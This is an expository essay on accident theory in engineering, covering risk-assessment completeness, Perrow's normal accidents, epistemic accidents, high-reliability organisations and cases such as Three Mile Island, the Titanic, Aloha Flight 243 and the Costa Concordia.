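Even if every number in the sum is right, the total is too low if the list leaves out any scenarios that could happen. This is called the *completeness problem*. *Unexampled Events, Resilience, and PRA*, written from a risk analyst's point of view, acknowledges that analysts try to list "all of the events we can think of". Suppose the listed scenarios add up to one accident in 20,000 years, and one forgotten scenario happens once in 2,000 years. The real frequency is then 11 times the calculated one, and more careful work on the listed scenarios would not reveal this.

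The first full assessment of this kind for nuclear power was the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), directed by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, one official, Stephen Hanauer, had asked beforehand, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" The study estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. Critics attacked its incomplete data, flawed calculations and unsound comparisons with other risks.

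In 1977 the NRC set up a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the Reactor Safety Study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978), Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues approved of the study's general method but were sure that it had understated its uncertainty. They also held that no set of fault trees can be strictly complete. Analysts can at most give good reasons to think that whatever they left out adds little to the total risk.

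The study's estimate was not necessarily too low, since cautious assumptions about the listed scenarios can outweigh the missing ones. Lewis said on the television programme The MacNeil/Lehrer Report that his group had no reason to think the study had either overstated or understated the risk. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the utilities' research body, made a stronger claim. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argues that the study's figures were most likely pessimistic and could not have been too optimistic by as much as a factor of four. But setting such a firm limit on the error requires assuming that no important scenario is missing.

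In January 1979 the NRC withdrew any endorsement of the study's executive summary and agreed that the peer review had been inadequate. The accident at Three Mile Island happened ten weeks later. The study's estimate implied about a 2.5 per cent chance of a core melting somewhere in the industry's first 500 reactor-years. One accident at those odds is a reason to doubt the estimate but does not refute it. The study had identified small leaks as an important route to a meltdown, but it was much weaker at accounting for operators who act on a mistaken belief, as those at Three Mile Island did.

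Overlooking a connection between systems can be as serious as overlooking an event. In March 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the insulation around some electrical cables. Cables for several safety systems ran close together, and Slovic and colleagues note that the fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems. An analyst who treated the five failures as independent and multiplied their probabilities would have got a tiny number, which would have been meaningless because one fire could damage all five systems.

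After Three Mile Island the nuclear industry made much more use of these assessments, and the American regulator, the NRC, now relies on them without treating them as complete. In its "risk-informed" approach, it weighs the calculated risk alongside safety margins and *defence in depth*, which means several layers of protection in case one fails. Its guidance on uncertainty, revised in 2017, separates risks that analysts know about but have left out of the model from risks that nobody has identified, which is close to the distinction between discounted and unimagined scenarios. Analysts can estimate a known omission separately or show that it is small, but for unidentified risks they have to depend on margins and on protection that works whatever the cause. After Fukushima, for example, the NRC ordered plants to be able to keep their fuel cool during a long loss of power, without requiring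 them to predict which natural disaster would cause it.

### Methods for finding hazards

Structured methods are supposed to help designers rely less on what happens to come to mind. In a *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), engineers ask how each part of a system could fail and what would follow. In a *hazard and operability study* (HAZOP), which chemical companies developed, a team goes through the plant's drawings and applies guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" to each flow. A team applying "reverse" would have considered Perrow's jammed valve, which caused no trouble until the liquid flowed backwards.

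Each method can still miss accidents. An FMEA usually considers failures one at a time, so it is poorly suited to finding the combinations that concerned Perrow. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), the agency relied on FMEA and other qualitative methods until the *Challenger* accident, then began to use fault trees and risk assessment more. A HAZOP depends on accurate drawings. The Fermi reactor's zirconium sheets weren't on its blueprints, so no team could have used those drawings to ask about the sheets.

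It is hard to measure how much these methods miss, because nobody has a complete list of hazards to check the results against. One alternative is to have two teams analyse the same thing and compare their results. Shebl, Franklin and Barber did this in 2009 with two British hospital teams, which each carried out a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) on the use of the same two antibiotics. Most of the failures each team listed were missing from the other's list.

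The overlap between two teams' lists of hazards can also be used to estimate roughly how many hazards both teams missed. Suppose each team finds 50 hazards, and 25 of them are the same. The second team found half of the first team's hazards. If it also found half of all hazards, the total is about 100. Together the teams found 75, which would leave about 25 that neither found. The number missed is probably higher, because a hazard that is hard for one team to think of is usually hard for the other too.

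### When imagination is an excuse

People who knew about a danger and accepted it have an obvious reason to describe the accident later as a failure of imagination, because few people will blame an engineer for missing a danger that nobody thought of. That explanation also gives engineers little to act on. In a 2019 discussion on a safety engineers' mailing list, one contributor complained that an article blaming aircraft accidents on lack of imagination offered no remedy.

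In Petroski's imagined history, where the *Titanic* crosses safely for years, the collision that finally comes is "theretofore unimaginable". But when he discussed the real sinking in an interview with Science Friday, he put more of the responsibility on people's decisions. The captain had been warned about icebergs, he said, and the causes were "some chance, some deliberate". (He also said the ship was trying to break a speed record, which it wasn't fast enough to do.)

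An old warning in the files doesn't show whether someone knowingly took a risk. American nuclear plants filed so many event reports before Three Mile Island that an investigator can find a warning of almost anything in them. It matters more how specific the warning was and what the people who could have changed the design did when they received it.

Slovic and colleagues list the DC-10 airliner among their examples of expert oversight, because its designers had not realized that a sudden loss of pressure in the cargo hold would destroy vital controls. That may be true of the original design, but the manufacturer soon had evidence of the danger. In a ground test in 1970, a cargo door blew open and part of the cabin floor collapsed. In June 1972 the same thing happened in flight over Windsor, Ontario, damaging the control cables under the floor, but the pilots landed the plane. About two weeks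 later Dan Applegate, an engineer at Convair, the subcontractor that built the fuselage, wrote a memo predicting that more doors would come open and that this would usually destroy the aircraft. Convair's managers worried about who would pay for changes and did not pass the memo on to the manufacturer. In March 1974 a cargo door came open on a Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris, and all 346 people on board died.

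## How does a failure of imagination differ from a normal accident?

The DC-10's cargo door was a single part with a known fault, so an engineer could predict the next accident after just one. Normal accidents are harder to learn from because no single part or event explains them.

An unimagined scenario is simpler, because only one event is missing from the designers' list. The two explanations differ on four points:

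| | Unimagined scenario | Normal accident |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the surprise come from? | An event the designers left out | An interaction among ordinary failures |
| Could anyone have foreseen it? | Yes, by asking about that event | Perhaps one combination, but not all of them |
| Does hindsight remove the danger? | It can, if people act on it | Only for one combination out of many |
| What is the remedy? | Plan for the event and add safety margins | Simplify the system, loosen the coupling or abandon it |

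### Foreseeing one accident or all of them

The sociologist John Downer (2010) argues in *Anatomy of a Disaster* that nobody can predict a normal accident, even in principle, because the small failures that combine to cause one look beforehand just like the many others that a working plant has all the time.

This seems too strong for Three Mile Island, because Michelson's memo had described the most important part of the sequence well over a year earlier. People can foresee a particular combination of failures, but they can't foresee all of them or know which of many worrying memos describes the combination that will happen.

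People can sometimes find an unimagined scenario by asking one question. If a naval architect in 1911 had asked what would happen after a scrape opened the *Titanic*'s first five compartments, the ship's builder could have worked out the answer with methods it already used. It did that calculation during the 1912 inquiry.

Hindsight also helps less after a normal accident. When the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis* was burning, a trained fire crew opened a door and met a series of explosions. They thought oil vapour was exploding, so they shut the door and gave up on that part of the ship. In fact, the heat had burst three small, empty gas tanks stored behind the door to be exchanged for full ones. In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow argued that a rule against storing empty tanks there would hardly make ships safer, since nobody knows where the next fire will be.

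In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow made a similar point about two American fighters that shot down two friendly helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994. The weather was clear, and the helicopters were following an announced flight plan. The organisational scholar Scott Snook traced the shooting to many small mistakes and to mismatches between the organisations involved. More than 1,000 flights had gone well before the shooting, and Perrow thought the hundreds of corrective steps that followed it were largely irrelevant.

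### Perrow's designers lacked imagination too

The two explanations overlap, because Perrow also said that designers had failed to think of something. Early in *Normal Accidents* he described the typical problem as "just something that never occurred to the designers". He wrote that the designers of Three Mile Island had not imagined that steam bubbles could give operators misleading information. The accident therefore involved a scenario the designers had missed as well as an interaction between failures.

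Lake Peigneur in Louisiana is harder still to classify. Perrow used it as an example of separate activities that turned out to be connected. Shipping companies, fishermen and tourists all used the lake, which lay above a salt mine. In 1980 an oil rig drilling in the lake apparently broke into the mine, and the lake drained into it within hours. Each group could have listed the dangers of its own work and still missed this one, because it came from the drilling and the mining together. But someone with a map of both could have foreseen it, and people who know about a mine can avoid drilling into it.

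The difference is whether a longer list of scenarios would have solved the problem. It would have helped at Lake Peigneur, but it helps much less in a plant where thousands of parts can affect one another, because no list can cover all the possible interactions.

### What kind of accident was the *Titanic*?

Perrow did not review the *Titanic* disaster in *Accidents, Normal*, but his criteria can be applied to it. The sinking meets one of the two conditions for a system accident, tight coupling, because the crew had no way to stop the water from spreading from one compartment to the next. Taller bulkheads would have allowed more slack. The *Great Eastern* also had 15 bulkheads across the hull, but they rose 30 feet above the waterline, according to *The RMS Titanic and its Times*, a lecture on the two ships.

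The sinking doesn't meet the other condition, interactive complexity. The compartments flooded in order, and people on board soon understood what was happening. Thomas Andrews, the shipbuilder's head of design, was aboard and inspected the damage. Joseph Boxhall, the fourth officer, testified that soon after the order to clear the boats, Captain Smith told him Andrews gave the ship "from an hour to an hour and a half". The ship lasted about an hour longer than that, but Andrews was right that it would sink. By contrast, the operators at Three Mile Island took more than two hours to discover they had a leak.

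The damage to the Titanic was a common-cause failure, because one iceberg opened several compartments. Perrow wrote that even the most linear systems have one source of complex interactions, their environment, because it can affect many parts at once. The two-compartment rule made sense if damage usually stayed near one place, but a scrape that has opened four compartments in a row can easily open a fifth. The damage was worse than the accident the ship was designed to survive.

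In Perrow's terms, the sinking was probably a component failure accident, and the ship belongs near the dam on his chart. The fit isn't perfect, because his definition requires a sequence that the designers anticipated. Harland and Wolff had not planned for this much damage, but they knew what happened to a ship when water got over its bulkheads.

Perrow's example of a crane is a closer match. A crane operator who sees a heavy load about to fall on a boiler knows what will follow, although this is not part of normal production. Perrow called this a *visible* interaction. He added that the designers may have thought of covering or moving the boiler but decided the accident was too unlikely to be worth the trouble. The *Titanic*'s builders seem to have left out an inner hull for a similar reason.

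### Many failures on one night

The loss of the *Titanic* can also be told as a story like Perrow's bad morning. The ship was steaming fast towards a region where other ships had reported ice. That evening the steamer *Mesaba* sent a warning about ice on the *Titanic*'s route, but the message never reached the bridge. The *Titanic*'s wireless operators worked for the Marconi company and were busy sending passengers' private messages. At about 11 p.m. the operator of the *Californian* tried to tell them that his ship had stopped in ice nearby, and one of them told him to keep quiet. The *Californian* had no other operator, and he went to bed shortly before the collision, so his ship missed the distress calls. The *Titanic* also had too few lifeboats.

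Scientific American's *Titanic* suggests motives for two of these failures. A fast first crossing was good publicity, and fewer lifeboats left more room for sundecks.

But a long list of failures isn't enough to make something a normal accident. Richard Cook, a doctor who studied accidents, argued in *How Complex Systems Fail* that every catastrophe requires several failures, because safeguards usually stop a single one. If he was right, we can't identify normal accidents by counting failures. Perrow's definition requires the failures to interact in a way nobody anticipated, and most of the Titanic's failures did not. Anyone would expect a ship that is moving fast and missing ice warnings to be more likely to hit ice, and the 1886 committee had discussed the shortage of lifeboats.

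Perrow also said that in the quintessential system accident, nobody does anything seriously wrong and there are no *production pressures* (demands to work faster or more cheaply). The *Titanic* does not fit this description well, since Mersey blamed commercial pressure for the habit of keeping up speed near ice.

The wireless is the best candidate for a hidden interaction. If lifeboats were meant only to ferry passengers to another ship, the number the *Titanic* needed depended on how soon that ship would come. That depended on when a wireless operator on some other company's ship went to bed. Probably nobody had considered this connection when planning for the *Titanic*'s safety. It helps to explain why so many people died, but it has nothing to do with why the ship sank.

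### Why Perrow thought shipping causes errors

Perrow called shipping an "error-inducing" system, meaning that the way the industry is organised encourages mistakes and defeats attempts to prevent them. Perrow compared it with aviation, which he thought did much better. Ships are harder to regulate, captains are under pressure to keep to schedules, and other officers are less likely to question them. Insurance pays for many of the losses, which makes owners complacent. Air travellers also include many influential people who can demand safety, whereas most of the people at risk on a cargo ship are its crew. (This last reason applies poorly to the *Titanic*, which carried some of the richest people in the world.)

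One of his examples was the *Torrey Canyon*, a tanker bound for a port in Wales in 1967. If the captain missed high water, he would have to wait five days for another suitable tide. The ship also sat too deep in the middle, so he needed to arrive four hours early to move oil between tanks and raise the middle by two inches. To save about six hours, he took a shortcut through the Scilly Islands at full speed. Fishing boats delayed his last turn. When the helmsman turned the wheel, nothing happened, because the captain had left the steering on automatic. The ship hit the rocks and lost its cargo of 100,000 tons of oil.

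Perrow thought the pressure to arrive on time had taken away slack and brought the ship closer to other hazards, making its situation more complex and more tightly coupled. Speed had a similar effect on the *Titanic*. Suppose a lookout sees an iceberg 1,500 feet ahead. At 22 knots the ship covers about 37 feet a second, so the officers have about 40 seconds to act. At half that speed they would have about 80 seconds, and the ship would need less room to stop.

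The US National Academies' *A Human Systems Perspective on Marine Navigation and Piloting* concludes, much as Perrow does, that the way the industry organises navigation, particularly the traditional command structure on board, "induces rather than reduces" the potential for human error. This explains why ships have so many accidents, but it doesn't show whether those are system accidents, because an industry that encourages mistakes will have plenty of ordinary component failure accidents too.

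### Aloha Airlines Flight 243

Some accidents fit neither explanation well. Downer proposed a third category, the *epistemic accident*, in which engineers act on a belief that they have good reasons to hold, and the belief turns out to be false. ("Epistemic" means to do with knowledge.)

His main example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243. On 28 April 1988, the Boeing 737 was flying between two Hawaiian islands at 24,000 feet when an 18-foot section of the cabin's roof and walls tore off. Clarabelle Lansing, a flight attendant, fell to her death, and 65 people were injured. The pilots managed to land.

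Boeing had designed the aircraft's skin so any tear would stay small. Metal strips called tear straps divided it into panels ten inches square. When a crack reached a strap, it was supposed to change direction so the skin would flap open around one panel and let the air out gradually. The design allowed for cracks up to 40 inches, because engineers expected the worst damage to come from a broken engine blade cutting through the skin.

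Boeing planned for a 40-inch crack as its design accident, and that planning failed in much the same way as the *Titanic*'s two-compartment rule. Boeing and the shipbuilders expected damage in one place, but the *Titanic* had small holes along its side, and the 737 had tiny cracks along a row of rivets.

Engineers knew such cracks formed around rivet holes as the metal aged. They believed the cracks grew slowly enough for inspectors to find one long before it reached 40 inches. But on Flight 243 many cracks were growing in a line, and each needed to grow only a little to meet the next. They suddenly joined into a crack too long for the tear straps to stop.

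The trouble had started in the factory, where Boeing joined the overlapping sheets of skin on its early 737s with a glue that came on tape. Workers had to keep the tape cold until they used it. If it was too cold, moisture collected on it and weakened the bond, and if it got too warm, the glue began to set early. Where the bond failed, salt water got between the sheets, corroded them and forced them apart. The rivets then carried more of the load, which made cracks around them more likely.

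### Why the tests missed the danger

Boeing had tested the design thoroughly. In one test, engineers drove two 15-inch blades into a pressurised section of fuselage. The holes were smaller than 40 inches and the skin flapped open safely, as predicted. In another, they pressurised and depressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times, simulating twice as many flights as they expected a 737 to make, and found no major cracks.

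But the half fuselage was new, had sound glue and was in a dry building. The Flight 243 aircraft dated from 1969 and flew in warm, salty air. Boeing later tested an older fuselage, but it also had sound glue and had not flown in Hawaii.

According to Downer, a fully realistic test would have taken decades and hundreds of aircraft. Engineers have to simplify, and they use their current theory to decide what they can leave out. If the theory wrongly treats a factor as unimportant, the test will probably leave that factor out. Boeing's engineers thought that wear depended mainly on the number of flights, so they tested for that. They could have tested a badly glued, corroded section if they had suspected it would behave so differently, but then they would already have doubted the belief that turned out to be wrong.

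### Which accidents teach more?

Downer argues that engineers learn much more from epistemic accidents than from normal accidents. They learned nothing new about valves from the stuck valve at Three Mile Island, and he thought the same plant could run for 10,000 years without repeating that exact combination of failures. A false belief about metal, by contrast, affects every aircraft whose design depends on it. If Flight 243 had disappeared into the ocean, other old 737s would probably have broken up in the same way. Two de Havilland Comets, early jet airliners, broke up within the first four months of 1954, the second before investigators had found that metal fatigue caused the first crash.

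Downer overstates the contrast. The most important part of the accident at Three Mile Island had already happened at Davis-Besse 18 months earlier. People can therefore learn something useful from a normal accident, at least at other plants with the same equipment and training.

Learning from an epistemic accident doesn't always prevent a repeat either. Downer wrote in 2010 that nothing like Flight 243 had happened since. The next year, cracks joined along a row of rivets on a Southwest Airlines 737 and opened a hole about five feet long in its roof. Investigators traced the cracks to faulty assembly work. The damage was much smaller than on Flight 243, and the aircraft landed safely.

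Flight 243 may not be a clear example of an epistemic accident. The industry had long known that some early 737s had bonding flaws that caused cracks, and the US National Transportation Safety Board criticised Aloha's maintenance. The airline replied that it had met all the regulator's requirements. Downer accepts that people will disagree about the case, and says his argument doesn't depend on it. If even the best engineering knowledge is uncertain, some reasonable beliefs will be false, and some of those will cause accidents. This shows epistemic accidents must exist, but not that they are common. Downer also admits that people could use the idea to escape blame.

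An accident's category can change as people learn. Downer counts the DC-10 door failures as epistemic accidents. That may be fair for the failure over Windsor, but by the time of the Paris crash the manufacturer could no longer reasonably believe in the design.

The *Titanic* has some features of an epistemic accident. American University (2019) describes its planners as scaling up a proven design, that of the 1899 liner *Oceanic*. Their ideas about safety also came from earlier accidents. In one of these, the *Suevic* ran onto rocks off Cornwall in 1907, but everyone survived, and salvors cut off the wrecked bow and brought the rest of the ship into port. So the builders had some reason to believe a damaged liner would stay afloat. But the sinking did not overturn any theory about how ships float, and the *Great Eastern* had already shown that a hull could need protection against a long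 opening. The builders seem to have misjudged how likely such damage was.

### The *Costa Concordia*

Hindsight about the *Titanic* did not stop a large passenger ship built after 1912 from sinking because something opened a long row of its compartments. On 13 January 2012 the cruise ship *Costa Concordia*, with 4,229 people on board, sailed too close to the Italian island of Giglio at night and hit a rock. The official report, the Marine Casualties Investigative Body's *Cruise Ship Costa Concordia*, describes a breach 53 metres (about 174 feet) long. Wilding estimated 200 feet for the *Titanic*. Five adjoining compartments flooded on each ship.

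According to Seatrade Cruise News, international rules required the *Costa Concordia* to withstand the flooding of two adjacent compartments, as the *Titanic*'s builders had required of their ship a century before. The investigators found that the ship met all applicable regulations, and doubted that even significant changes would make a ship unsinkable with more than two adjoining compartments flooded. After about 40 minutes the water reached the deck at the top of the bulkheads and ran down a stairway into a sixth compartment.

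By 2012, regulators and builders had known about this kind of damage for a century and still accepted ships that could not survive it, which made it a discounted scenario rather than an unimagined one. After an accident, people know to consider that scenario, but they still have to decide whether protecting against it is worth the cost.

Hindsight was more useful in protecting the people on board. Fewer than one in 100 of them died, compared with about two in three on the *Titanic*. This was partly because the law now required lifeboats for everyone. But luck also helped. After the ship lost its engines and steering, the wind and current carried it back to the island, where it grounded close to the port.

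The crew used the available time badly. Within 16 minutes of the collision they had reported serious flooding to the captain, Francesco Schettino, but he sent a distress message only after 53 minutes, when the coastguard pressed him. The order to abandon ship came 16 minutes after that. The *Titanic* had called for help after about 35 minutes. Before the collision, none of the officers on the *Costa Concordia*'s bridge seems to have warned Schettino or urged him to turn faster. Perrow complained about this kind of silence in shipping.

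One part of the accident looks more like a normal accident. The flooded compartments contained the main generators and the propulsion motors, so the ship lost its main power at once. The emergency generator started as designed, but then worked only intermittently and could not supply the equipment the crew needed. The Marine Casualties Investigative Body blamed this partly on the complexity of the electrical network, which had flood damage that nobody could see.

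The investigators still called human behaviour the root cause and put most of the blame on the captain. *The 'Titanic Syndrome'* (Alexander, 2012) concludes instead that no single factor dominated and that failures of the whole system mattered as much as human error. It adds that many more people could have died if circumstances had been only slightly different.

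## Can careful organisations or better engineering prevent such accidents?

A few organisations run hazardous technology with very few accidents. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, called them *high-reliability organisations* and thought their habits explained their safety. For example, even the most junior sailor on the flight deck of an American aircraft carrier has a duty to stop flight operations if something looks wrong, whereas none of the officers on the bridge of the *Costa Concordia* seems to have challenged the captain. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and her colleagues put more trust in design, and think Perrow gave up on design too soon.

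### Landing aircraft on a ship

Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, describe flight operations on the aircraft carriers *Carl Vinson* and *Enterprise*. A senior officer told them to picture San Francisco Airport with one short runway that rocks from side to side. Aircraft take off and land at the same time, crews refuel them with the engines running, and live bombs lie around a deck wet with salt water and oil. Many of the crew are about 20, and almost the whole crew changes every 40 months. Probably nobody in the Navy knows every task involved.

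An aircraft lands on a carrier by catching its hook on a cable stretched across the deck. Teams below set four engines that control how hard the cables pull, according to the aircraft's weight. A setting for too heavy an aircraft can tear the hook out, and a setting for too light a one can let the aircraft roll off the end of the deck into the sea. Up to a dozen people around the ship may listen to the settings and catch a wrong one. By April 1987, aircraft had made 250,000 of these landings on the *Enterprise*, which took about a million settings, and there was no record of a wrong setting causing the loss of an aircraft.

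Experienced sailors thought the whole fleet had made six or seven serious setting errors in 20 years, and the researchers put the rate at about one in a million. This is plausible, because a deployment takes 30,000 to 40,000 settings, so a dozen carriers that each deployed every 18 months would make about 5.6 million in 20 years, or one serious error per 900,000. But the error count relies on memory and covers only one task. Dulac and colleagues point out that the accident rate for carrier landings as a whole is high compared with many other dangerous activities.

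### What the researchers credited

An aircraft carrier has a steep formal chain of command, but the flight deck doesn't work that way because events there happen too fast for anyone to ask permission. A sailor who stops operations by mistake isn't punished, and one who was right is often praised publicly. The people guiding an aircraft in to land also talk constantly over several channels. Experienced listeners don't follow every word, but they react almost at once to anything out of the routine.

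The researchers had expected the constant turnover to be a weakness, and it did cause confusion. But it also forced everyone to keep teaching and learning, and new officers questioned procedures that the older petty officers then had to defend. Rochlin and colleagues thought this protected the ship from the complacency of a stable workplace. Training a changing crew takes time, though. When the Navy cut one carrier's training period by two weeks to save money, the crew had to finish training during a difficult exercise at sea, and the risks were visibly higher.

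They also credited redundancy, mostly in people. Many officers could do several jobs besides their own, and some units normally worked below capacity so they could take over if another failed.

Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini (1991) addressed Perrow's dilemma about who should be in control by describing organisations that change how they work as conditions change. People follow rules and rank in ordinary times, defer to whoever has the relevant skill when the work speeds up, and switch to rehearsed responses in an emergency. In air traffic control, for example, colleagues may gather behind a controller who is getting too busy and point out aircraft that need attention.

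The psychologist Karl Weick (1987) thought culture could largely replace central control. If people share assumptions, managers can let them decide alone and still expect consistent decisions. Stories and simulations can also partly replace learning by trial and error, which is a poor method when one error may be a disaster. Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later turned such findings into advice for managers. *High reliability organizations*, an essay on the subject, lists five maxims: notice weak signals, avoid extreme simplification, stay close to operations, remain able to recover, and defer to expertise. It adds that the maxims omit several things other researchers consider important, such as a safety executive who is independent of production.

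The first maxim is the hardest to follow, because it doesn't tell anyone which of a nuclear industry's many event reports matter.

To identify these practices, the researchers chose organisations with good safety records and looked for what they had in common. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues object in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that this can't show that the practices caused the good records. An organisation with a bad record might have the same practices. The researchers also studied only parts of larger organisations, such as flight operations on an aircraft carrier, and *Organizing for Reliability* acknowledges that these units weren't necessarily representative of the whole.

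### Sagan's test

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the record of American nuclear weapons. He described the optimists' belief, as quoted in *High reliability organizations*, as being that "organizations, properly designed and managed, can compensate for well-known human frailties". He worked out what each theory predicted, then used declassified records and interviews to examine how the military had behaved.

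| | High-reliability theory | Perrow's theory |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Can put safety first | Have to trade safety against other goals |
| Backups | Make the system safer | Can add hidden interactions and false confidence |
| Authority | Well-trained people near the problem can decide | Complexity and tight coupling need opposite kinds of control |
| Learning | People learn from near misses | Blame and secrecy get in the way |

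Sagan tested Perrow's theory on a hard case, the US nuclear forces. They had never had an accidental nuclear explosion, and they had plenty of money, strict discipline and a very strong reason to be careful.

One of the near misses happened on the night of 25 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis. A guard at a military base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm, which was connected to other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, someone had wired the alarm wrongly, and it rang the bell that ordered nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots had been told that there would be no practice alerts, so they had reason to think a war had started. An officer learned from Duluth that there was no attack, and someone drove a car onto the runway, flashing its lights to stop the aircraft.

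Another involved a safeguard. The United States had a radar at Thule, in Greenland, to detect Soviet missiles. If headquarters lost contact with Thule, it would need to know whether the Soviet Union had destroyed the base or the communications had failed, so the Air Force kept a B-52 bomber flying nearby to check. The bomber carried four hydrogen bombs. On 21 January 1968, foam cushions near a heating vent caught fire, the crew bailed out, and the aircraft crashed on the sea ice a few miles from the base. The ordinary explosives in the bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion.

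Sagan considered what would have happened if the aircraft had hit the radar and a bomb had exploded fully. Headquarters would have received a sensor report of a nuclear explosion and lost contact with both the base and the aircraft, which was there to explain such a loss. Headquarters would have expected to see the same things in a surprise attack. The planners apparently hadn't considered this possibility when they sent the bomber to Thule.

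Sagan concluded that the evidence supported Perrow's theory much more than high-reliability theory. He also found that people in the military had sometimes hidden or explained away near misses, which made it harder for the organisation to learn from them.

Leveson and colleagues point out that an optimist could say the safeguards worked in the near misses Sagan describes, because someone or something stopped the sequence each time. The lack of an accidental war doesn't settle the matter either. Even with a 1 per cent chance of one every year, there would probably have been none between the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949 and Sagan's book.

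The Volk Field case is stronger evidence for Perrow's theory than the absence of deaths might suggest, because stopping the aircraft depended partly on an officer's luck in getting through to Duluth in time. The Thule case shows that a safeguard can create a new way for disaster to happen, though the greatest danger there was an event that didn't occur.

La Porte replied in 1994 that Sagan had created a straw man. He said that he and his colleagues had described how some unusual organisations worked, and had not claimed that anyone who copied them would be free of accidents. The defence is fair, but it makes their findings a much weaker challenge to Perrow.

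Perrow welcomed Sagan's book in an article published the same year. He thought the optimists believed that organisations could avoid nearly all serious accidents if they tried hard enough. Perrow himself believed that even a great effort would eventually fail in a complex and tightly coupled system. He also thought Sagan had shown that organisations often don't try that hard, because their members have other interests to protect.

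Even if Perrow was right about system accidents, careful organisations could still prevent many other accidents through good management. By his own account, most accidents, including some of the worst, were not system accidents.

### Were the safe systems tightly coupled?

Dulac and colleagues think the Berkeley researchers and Perrow were talking about different kinds of system. In their view, aircraft carriers and air traffic control are neither interactively complex nor tightly coupled, so Perrow's theory would predict their good safety records.

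Air traffic control is the clearest case. Its designers divided the sky into sectors that hardly affect one another, and controllers follow strict procedures when handing aircraft between sectors. They also keep aircraft well apart. If an aircraft is flying 60 miles an hour faster than the one in front, a five-mile gap gives the controller five minutes to deal with it. Two jets flying straight at each other, each at 500 miles an hour, would cover the same gap in 18 seconds, which is one reason to keep aircraft going in opposite directions at different heights. Rochlin and colleagues noticed this slack themselves and wrote in a footnote that controllers deliberately stay "far away from the edge".

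This reasoning can become circular, because if people call every safe system loosely coupled, no safe system can count against Perrow's theory. Perrow admitted that knowing how often some systems had accidents might have influenced where he placed them on his chart. Air traffic control largely avoids this problem, because anyone can check the five-mile rule without looking at the accident record.

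The argument is weaker for carriers. They have some slack, because an aircraft that misses the cable can usually go round again, and in peacetime the captain can cancel flights in bad weather. But the landings themselves leave very little time. The *Enterprise* hit a rock off San Diego in peacetime, and Rochlin and colleagues suspected that an unusually demanding exercise was partly to blame. This casts doubt on Dulac and colleagues' claim that peacetime carriers had no conflict between safety and other goals, though they cite the grounding as a sign of what combat does to safety.

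Air traffic control can lose its slack too. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Swiss controller was handling two workstations alone while technicians did maintenance on the phone and main radar systems. He noticed late that a Russian airliner and a cargo jet were converging over Überlingen in Germany, and told the airliner to descend. Both aircraft also had an automatic collision-warning system, which instructed the airliner to climb and the cargo jet to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller's instruction and the cargo crew followed the system's, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board. The warning system was an extra safeguard, but it had no link to the controller, so he didn't know what instructions it had given the pilots.

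The system has also changed more than Leveson and colleagues suggest when they write that it has essentially stayed the same for 30 years. Vaughan (2023), for example, examined how it responded to a staff shortage and the arrival of automation at the same time.

### When local judgement isn't enough

A sailor on an aircraft carrier can safely stop a landing without knowing much about the rest of the ship, because there is usually little other traffic and the aircraft can try again. At a busy airport, a pilot who breaks off a landing may avoid one danger and fly into another. Leveson and colleagues mention near misses in which aircraft broke off landings and came too close to others taking off from a crossing runway. The pilots were right to break off, but they couldn't see everything happening around the airport, so someone had to change the runway procedures.

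The same problem can arise when nobody is in a hurry. On 6 March 1987, the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. Water flooded the car deck, the ship capsized within minutes, and 193 people died. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen traced the accident to separate decisions about the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo and the timetable. The people who made these decisions didn't know how they would combine, so asking each person to be more careful in their own job might not have helped.

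Leveson and colleagues found one organisation that seemed to put safety above everything else, the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme. It exists to keep water out of submarines and to help them recover if it gets in. In 45 years the Navy had not lost a submarine in the programme to hull failure. But SUBSAFE covers one kind of danger, and it doesn't have to compete for customers. Most organisations exist to do something other than stay safe. NASA, for example, gave shuttle employees a screensaver counting down to an International Space Station deadline before the space shuttle *Columbia* was lost in 2003.

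### Accidents in which nothing fails

Perrow and the high-reliability theorists both assumed that accidents begin when something fails. Dulac and colleagues reply that this isn't always true, citing the loss of the Mars Polar Lander in 1999. As the spacecraft descended, it unfolded its legs, which briefly produced the same signal as a landing. Engineers knew the legs could do this, but the programmers had been told that the signal meant the spacecraft had landed, so the software shut off the engines while the spacecraft was still in the air. It crashed even though the legs and the software had both worked as specified.

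Dulac and colleagues therefore separate reliability from safety. A part is reliable if it keeps meeting its specification, but the specification may be wrong. A second copy of the lander's software would have made the same mistake. Extra human checks have a similar weakness. One airliner flying from Miami lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had left the rubber seals off the newly fitted plugs in each.

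The lander accident doesn't fit Perrow's definition of a system accident very well, because he wrote about interacting failures and the two parts involved were sound. But they interacted in a way their designers had missed, which fits the spirit of his theory, so the accident could be seen as supporting the theory as much as challenging it.

### Remedies other than redundancy

Perrow argued that extra safeguards add complexity. Dulac and colleagues agree, and say that redundancy is among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe. They would rather remove the danger, simplify the design or add slack.

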